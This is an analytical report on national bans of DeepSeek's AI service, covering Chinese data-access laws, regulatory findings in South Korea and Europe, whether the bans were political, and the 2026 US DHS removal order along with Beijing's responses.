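| Hand over the draft from a server in Australia, against Australian law | Only if "collect" includes handing over and "laws" includes Australian law | Yes |
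| Record what officials type on phones in Australia, against Australian law but with Chinese approval | Only if "laws" includes Australian law | Yes |
| Store extra data in China, against Chinese law | Yes | No, because it does not cover storage |

The ministry's two denials do not answer Foster. To do that, the ministry would have had to say that it does not ask for foreign users' data on Chinese servers even when Chinese law allows it to.

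If the official had run DeepSeek's open weights on the department's own computers, the company would have received no data for a Chinese agency to demand. But Christakis warns in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the model itself would still have security weaknesses.

### Where users' data went

In early 2025, the Canadian company Feroot Security deciphered a heavily disguised script on the login page of DeepSeek's website. Tau (2025) reported in the Associated Press story *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* that the script contained links to the authentication and identity systems of China Mobile, a state-owned company that American regulators had barred from operating in the United States in 2019. The code also appeared to record details of the user's device, as technology companies everywhere do for security and advertising.

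Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary checked the finding for the AP, and both confirmed the links. But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. The analysis covered the website but not the mobile app.

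The links lead to authentication systems, so they may only help some people log in. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, said that Americans were unknowingly allowing China to survey them, but his company's tests had shown much less than that.

Carelessness also exposed DeepSeek's data that winter. Wiz Research found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret software keys, according to Christakis. An intelligence agency from any country could have read it without asking DeepSeek for the data.

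The South Korean findings are firmer because the privacy regulator, the PIPC, questioned the company and inspected its service. The PIPC published its results on 24 April 2025. It found that DeepSeek, when it launched in Korea in January, had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) reports four to five recipients.

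One of them was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts as well as information about their devices, networks and apps. In February, when DeepSeek suspended new downloads, the PIPC had said only that user information was going to ByteDance.

DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had used Volcano Engine to improve the service for users. Christakis and Raj add security as a second reason. The PIPC considered it unnecessary to send the prompts themselves, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

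The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The company had ten days to accept the recommendations, which would then have the force of an official order. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted them and had 60 days to report on its compliance, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial.

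DeepSeek had already fixed some other problems during the inspection. It added age checks for new users, and on 17 March it began letting users keep their prompts out of its AI training, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*.

The PIPC showed that Volcano Engine, a commercial company rather than a government agency, had received people's prompts without their consent. This gave Chinese agencies a second Chinese company they could ask for the prompts, but the PIPC did not show that any agency had asked.

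Guo responded the same day. According to Global Times, he said he was not aware of the specific situation, then repeated the February denial almost word for word and again accused others of politicizing trade and technology. MLex's *China denies data collection, storage requests amid South Korea's DeepSeek allegations* (2025) summarizes the denial as being about data that companies collect or store unlawfully "for the government".

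But Guo did not address the PIPC's finding that DeepSeek had sent people's data to other companies without their consent. The PIPC had not accused the Chinese government of anything. In February Guo had said that Beijing asks its companies to obey local laws abroad, and the PIPC had found that DeepSeek did not.

### Direct collection or a "transfer"?

The PIPC's complaint was about data that DeepSeek passed on to others. In Europe, lawyers disagree about an earlier step, when the user's prompt first reaches DeepSeek. Berlin's data protection commissioner said in June 2025 that DeepSeek was transferring personal data to China without adequate safeguards. The GDPR's chapter on transfers requires a company that sends data abroad to ensure protection essentially equivalent to Europe's, and the EU has never recognized China's protection as adequate.

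Christakis thinks this is the wrong chapter. In an ordinary transfer, a company in Europe collects the data and then exports it. With DeepSeek, a prompt typed in Rome goes directly from the user to the Chinese company that decides what to do with it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, uses this situation as an example in its guidelines and concludes that the transfer chapter "does not apply".

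Under DeepSeek's February 2025 policy, storing European users' data in China may involve "a direct provision of your personal data to us or a transfer". Christakis suggests that "a transfer" may refer to cases involving third parties.

The duty of security, on which the Garante relied, applies in either case. Chinese state access is relevant to that duty because a company that cannot refuse an agency's demand will struggle to promise that nobody else will see the data. A year after R1's release, Christakis found that DeepSeek had still not been open about possible access by Chinese authorities under national security laws.

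### Has the Chinese state obtained any of it?

DeepSeek says openly that users' data goes to China, but neither Feroot nor the PIPC produced evidence that Chinese officials had obtained any of it.

The most direct allegation came in June 2025, when a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official also alleged that the company was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to McNamee's summary of the Reuters story. The summary gives no document, technical finding or other evidence for this. American intelligence agencies may have secret evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

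McNamee also mentions a claim by American lawmakers that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. Feroot had found the connection in the code but had not seen any data pass through it.

Guo's denial could be literally true even if the State Department official was right, since a company that shares data willingly may not need to be asked. In that case, Foster's worry would still have been justified.

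Cory, who is highly critical of Beijing, told the commission in April 2026 that public evidence was not enough to show whether China was deliberately using its companies' expansion abroad to gather foreign data. He also noted that China has no transparency rule that would reveal when its agencies obtain data from a company. The lack of public proof is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese agencies have never obtained data from DeepSeek.

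## Were the bans political, as Beijing said?

Beijing's charge that the bans were political is strongest against American measures aimed at Chinese AI in general and weakest against the privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea. Guo Jiakun did not say how to tell when a government had stretched the concept of national security too far.

Outsiders cannot see a government's motives, but they can check how it behaved. A government acting mainly for political reasons would probably spare similar products from friendlier countries, publish little evidence, give the company no way to fix the problem, and ban more than the risk required. This behavior would not prove a political motive, because officials with honest security concerns also withhold evidence, and a ban can win votes and still address a real risk.

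The table applies these tests to five measures from early 2025 and to an order that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public in October 2026.

| Measure | Did non-Chinese companies face similar action? | Did the authority publish its evidence? | Could DeepSeek fix the problem? | Did the scope match the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy order | Yes, OpenAI in 2023 | Yes, in the order | In principle, by complying with EU law | Yes |
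| South Korea's download pause | Yes, OpenAI in 2023 | Yes, in April 2025 | Yes, and downloads resumed | Yes |
| South Korean ministries' blocks | Partly, through advice on ChatGPT | Brief reasons only | No clear route | Yes |
| Australia's device ban | Yes, a Russian company | Reasons, but no threat assessment | No clear route | Mostly |
| Virginia's ban | Not in this order | It cited studies | No clear route | Broader, because it covers visitors' phones |
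| DHS order of 2026 | Yes, a Swiss-based company under the same law | Partly | Limited recourse | Broader, because it covers products that may send nothing to China |

### ChatGPT, Kaspersky and "country agnostic"

In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, fined OpenAI that July for reporting a data leak late. Both regulators were enforcing general privacy laws that apply to companies from any country, so their later action against DeepSeek is hardly evidence of bias against China.

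The reporter who questioned Guo on 6 February 2025 listed India among the countries that had restricted DeepSeek. But according to Reuters, the Indian finance ministry told staff in a memo to avoid AI tools on office devices, and named ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek. Reuters also reported that the South Korean government urged caution with both in a notice of 4 February. The Korean ministries went further with DeepSeek and blocked it.

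Australia's ban named only DeepSeek. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the reason was the risk to government systems, not the app's country of origin. Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications disputed this, telling the Global Times that if Australia were really worried about technological risks, it would have taken the same action against OpenAI and other American companies that had "integrated with DeepSeek".

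OpenAI is an odd example because it sells its own models, but Microsoft and other American companies had begun hosting DeepSeek's R1 by then. Liu was right that Australia left American companies alone. A reasonable explanation is that when an American company runs the open weights on its own servers, users' prompts go to that company and not to DeepSeek in Hangzhou, so a Chinese agency cannot demand them from DeepSeek.

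This explanation depends on DeepSeek being Chinese, which makes Burke's account hard to accept. Justin Bassi, the executive director of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, criticized the government's claim that its ban was "country agnostic". His criticism seems right, because Stephanie Foster, who issued the ban, had warned of orders from a foreign government, and how much such orders matter depends on which government gives them.

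Later that month, Australia also banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, from government systems. So it was not singling out China, but it evidently trusts some governments more than others. That is a political judgement in a broad sense, and also a normal part of protecting state secrets.

Some American proposals fit Beijing's charge better. In early 2025, lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to ban DeepSeek "and other Chinese AI models" from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). As described there, the bills would cover a Chinese model even if an American company ran it and no data left the country. Their sponsors could argue that a model itself might be dangerous, but they would need evidence other than Foster's.

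### Evidence and a way back

Australia did not publish the threat assessment behind its ban, so outsiders cannot tell whether its agencies had also found something worse or had found nothing at all. They can still check much of Foster's argument, because it draws on DeepSeek's privacy policy and Chinese law, which are both public.

Virginia's order cited published studies that found DeepSeek transmitted unencrypted data, was vulnerable to jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and failed to block harmful requests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. Only the first flaw directly affects the secrecy of state data. DeepSeek could have fixed all three, but that would not have resolved Virginia's other concern, access by the Chinese government.

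The clearest evidence against the charge comes from South Korea. DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's corrections, and downloads resumed about ten weeks after they stopped. A regulator looking for an excuse to keep out a Chinese competitor is unlikely to have let it back so soon.

Berlin's data protection commissioner gave DeepSeek a similar opportunity on 6 May 2025, asking it to remove its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China unlawfully, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, according to the commissioner's press release (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2025). On 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked both companies to promptly consider blocking them.

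Liu Gang, a Chinese economist, told the Global Times that the German authority was acting "without any evidence" and called its decision "pure bias against Chinese companies". His criticism is unfair, since DeepSeek itself disclosed that it stored data in China, and the commissioner named the article of EU law that she thought the company had broken. Liu could have made a better case by challenging the decision on legal grounds, because European lawyers disagree about whether that article applies to DeepSeek.

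DeepSeek had no comparable way to get the device bans lifted. This is only weak evidence of a political motive, because a new privacy policy would not reassure a government that fears Chinese agencies can demand data from a Chinese company, and DeepSeek cannot change Chinese law.

### Did the bans go further than the risk?

Most of the early device bans were narrow, and South Australia and Victoria even exempted certain models that agencies run themselves.

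The US Navy's memo is harder to defend, because it also bans private use. A sailor who ran the open weights on a home computer with no internet connection would break the rule without sending anything to China. The Navy cited "ethical concerns" as well as security, and a model could produce biased answers or faulty code wherever it runs. Those are reasons to test a model before using it for official work, but they hardly justify a ban on private use.

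### How China treats foreign AI

China restricts foreign AI too. Article 20 of its 2023 interim rules on generative AI lets the internet regulator have foreign services blocked if they do not comply with Chinese law. American chatbots are absent from mainland China partly because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there.

Many Chinese users get access to American models anyway, through resellers. In 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that using third-party tools to reach these models may expose people to espionage. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, the ministry's worries included poor encryption, resellers that swap one model for another, and services that keep users' data.

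The ministry's warning was probably sound. TechRadar cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found services openly reselling access to Anthropic's Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Some relied on stolen credit card data. Using such a service is much riskier than using an official app, so the warning is not an exact parallel to the DeepSeek bans.

Still, the ministry's reasoning is close to Foster's. The ministry treats who receives a user's prompts as a matter of national security, and it did not have to show that a foreign spy had already read any of them. Beijing can't consistently call that reasoning an overstretch when Australia uses it.

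In October 2026 Beijing also proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted, according to a headline and summary in the Global Times. The commerce ministry said the aim was to ensure safety and encourage open-source development. That may be true, but restricting exports seems to conflict with Guo's statement in February 2025 that AI should be open source so that all countries could benefit.

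This suggests that Beijing objects mainly to restrictions on Chinese companies, and much less to mixing security with technology policy. It doesn't prove that the bans on DeepSeek were justified, since two governments can both misuse national security as a reason for restrictions.

### Restrictions after February 2025

By mid-March 2025, bureaus of the US Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek on government devices. Freifeld (2025), in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, also reported that lawmakers had written to American governors on 3 March, urging them to do the same. The lawmakers said DeepSeek's users were "unknowingly sharing highly sensitive, proprietary information with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. They treated a risk as a fact, because nobody had shown publicly that the party was receiving the data.

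Reporters asked the foreign ministry about the American plans twice in March 2025. On 10 March, the spokesperson Mao Ning repeated the charge of politicization and the pledge to protect Chinese companies, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 10, 2025* (2025). She gave almost the same two sentences on 18 March, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 18, 2025* (2025). She did not repeat Guo's denial either time.

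The Czech Republic banned DeepSeek from its public administration in July 2025 because of security concerns, according to Table.Media's *Czech Republic* (2025). In December 2025 the United States passed a law against using DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

Politics apparently helped DeepSeek for a while in 2026. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that American companies need special permission to supply. A headline from the financial news service Newsquawk, *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), cited unnamed sources for a report that Washington had held back these listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The Miami Herald reported that the department had added nobody to the list since the previous October, its longest such gap, and had not directly explained why.

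If the sources were right, diplomacy led American officials to put off a restriction on DeepSeek that they thought national security required, which is the opposite of what Beijing alleges.

### The American order of 2026

DHS ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The order lists a release date of 24 July 2026, but the public learned of it only when DHS filed a notice on 19 October, 87 days later by EconoTimes' count. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the notice the next day. The fullest account of its contents is Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

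The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a council of federal officials reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the council may use non-public information, and the supplier has only limited recourse once an order is issued. DeepSeek may therefore never see all the evidence against it.

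An earlier order under the same law excluded Acronis, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company, from the intelligence agencies' purchases, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains. So American officials do not use the law only against Chinese companies, though one other case is weak evidence of whether they apply it evenly.

The US government has also labeled an American company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. According to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, the label followed a months-long dispute with the Defense Department over the company's restrictions on how its AI could be used. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld one designation, while a court in California found another to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The second ruling gives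 Beijing some reason to be suspicious of such labels, although it does not concern DeepSeek.

DHS gave several reasons for its order:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure.
- Creating an account on a service that DeepSeek hosts involves giving it personal information, and DeepSeek may also track users.
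- Prompts from government employees or contractors may send sensitive data to China.
- Security researchers had found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app.
- The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

The first three reasons are close to Foster's, and DHS worded them fairly carefully. DHS described DeepSeek as privately owned and, according to Bot Mutiny, warned of what might happen to data without alleging that Beijing had already obtained any. The order cites public sources, including DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee's report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure.

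The order covers DeepSeek's own service and also "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which would probably include an American company's product that runs the open weights on American servers. Liu Wei had complained in 2025 that Australia spared such companies, but DHS did not spare them. DHS's concerns about Chinese servers, accounts and the iPhone app do not apply to such a product. Only the warning about the models themselves clearly applies, and DHS said just that they "may" contain malware.

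This is the weakest part of the order. An agency could reasonably keep an untested model out of a sensitive system, but that argument would apply to open weights from any country. DHS would need to show why DeepSeek's weights are more dangerous. Its public reasons do not show this well, though it may have secret evidence.

Agencies with a "compelling justification" could ask for an exception within 60 days. The order exempts national security systems and does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

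The order may have little practical effect. It covers 102 agencies, but ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) found no public sign that any of them had been using DeepSeek in their working systems. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies may also struggle to find DeepSeek inside other companies' products.

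The US government also had a commercial complaint. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting huge amounts of output from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Companies can use such output to train their own models, a technique called distillation. The DHS order could not have cited this accusation, because its listed date is more than six weeks earlier. Officials may have had both data security and competition in mind.

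### Beijing's replies in October 2026

On 20 October, AFP asked the foreign ministry about the order and mentioned the possible transfer of sensitive data to China. Mao again answered in two sentences, saying that China opposed politicizing technology and trade and "overstretching" national security, and would "resolutely safeguard" Chinese businesses' lawful rights and interests. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 20, 2026* (2026) contains nothing more on DeepSeek.

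Guo had also made both points on 6 February 2025. But Mao left out his assurance about data protection and his denial, although AFP's question gave her an obvious chance to include them. The omission does not show a retreat, because she had also left them out in March 2025 and then gave the denial about TikTok that July. But the ministry did not respond to the American concern about data.

The commerce ministry said much more that day. Its spokesperson called the American measures "discriminatory", urged Washington to revoke them and said China would take "all necessary measures". Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) limits this threat to "any action that substantively harms China's interests", a condition that Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) omits.

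The spokesperson responded to concerns about data by citing China's Cybersecurity Law and its privacy law. This does not address DHS's concern about the access that Chinese law gives to intelligence agencies. The spokesperson also said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate, but DeepSeek had admitted falling short of that in South Korea.

*China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who warned that the restrictions could raise the cost of AI and hurt innovation. If few or no agencies were using DeepSeek, the direct cost to the government is probably low, but companies that sell to it may have to replace DeepSeek's models with more expensive ones.

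China does not appear to have retaliated over the order since then. Its proposed limits on AI exports came out the week before the notice, so they were not a response to it. Both governments also had a reason to avoid a larger quarrel. Chan (2026) reported in *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November, probably with AI on the agenda.
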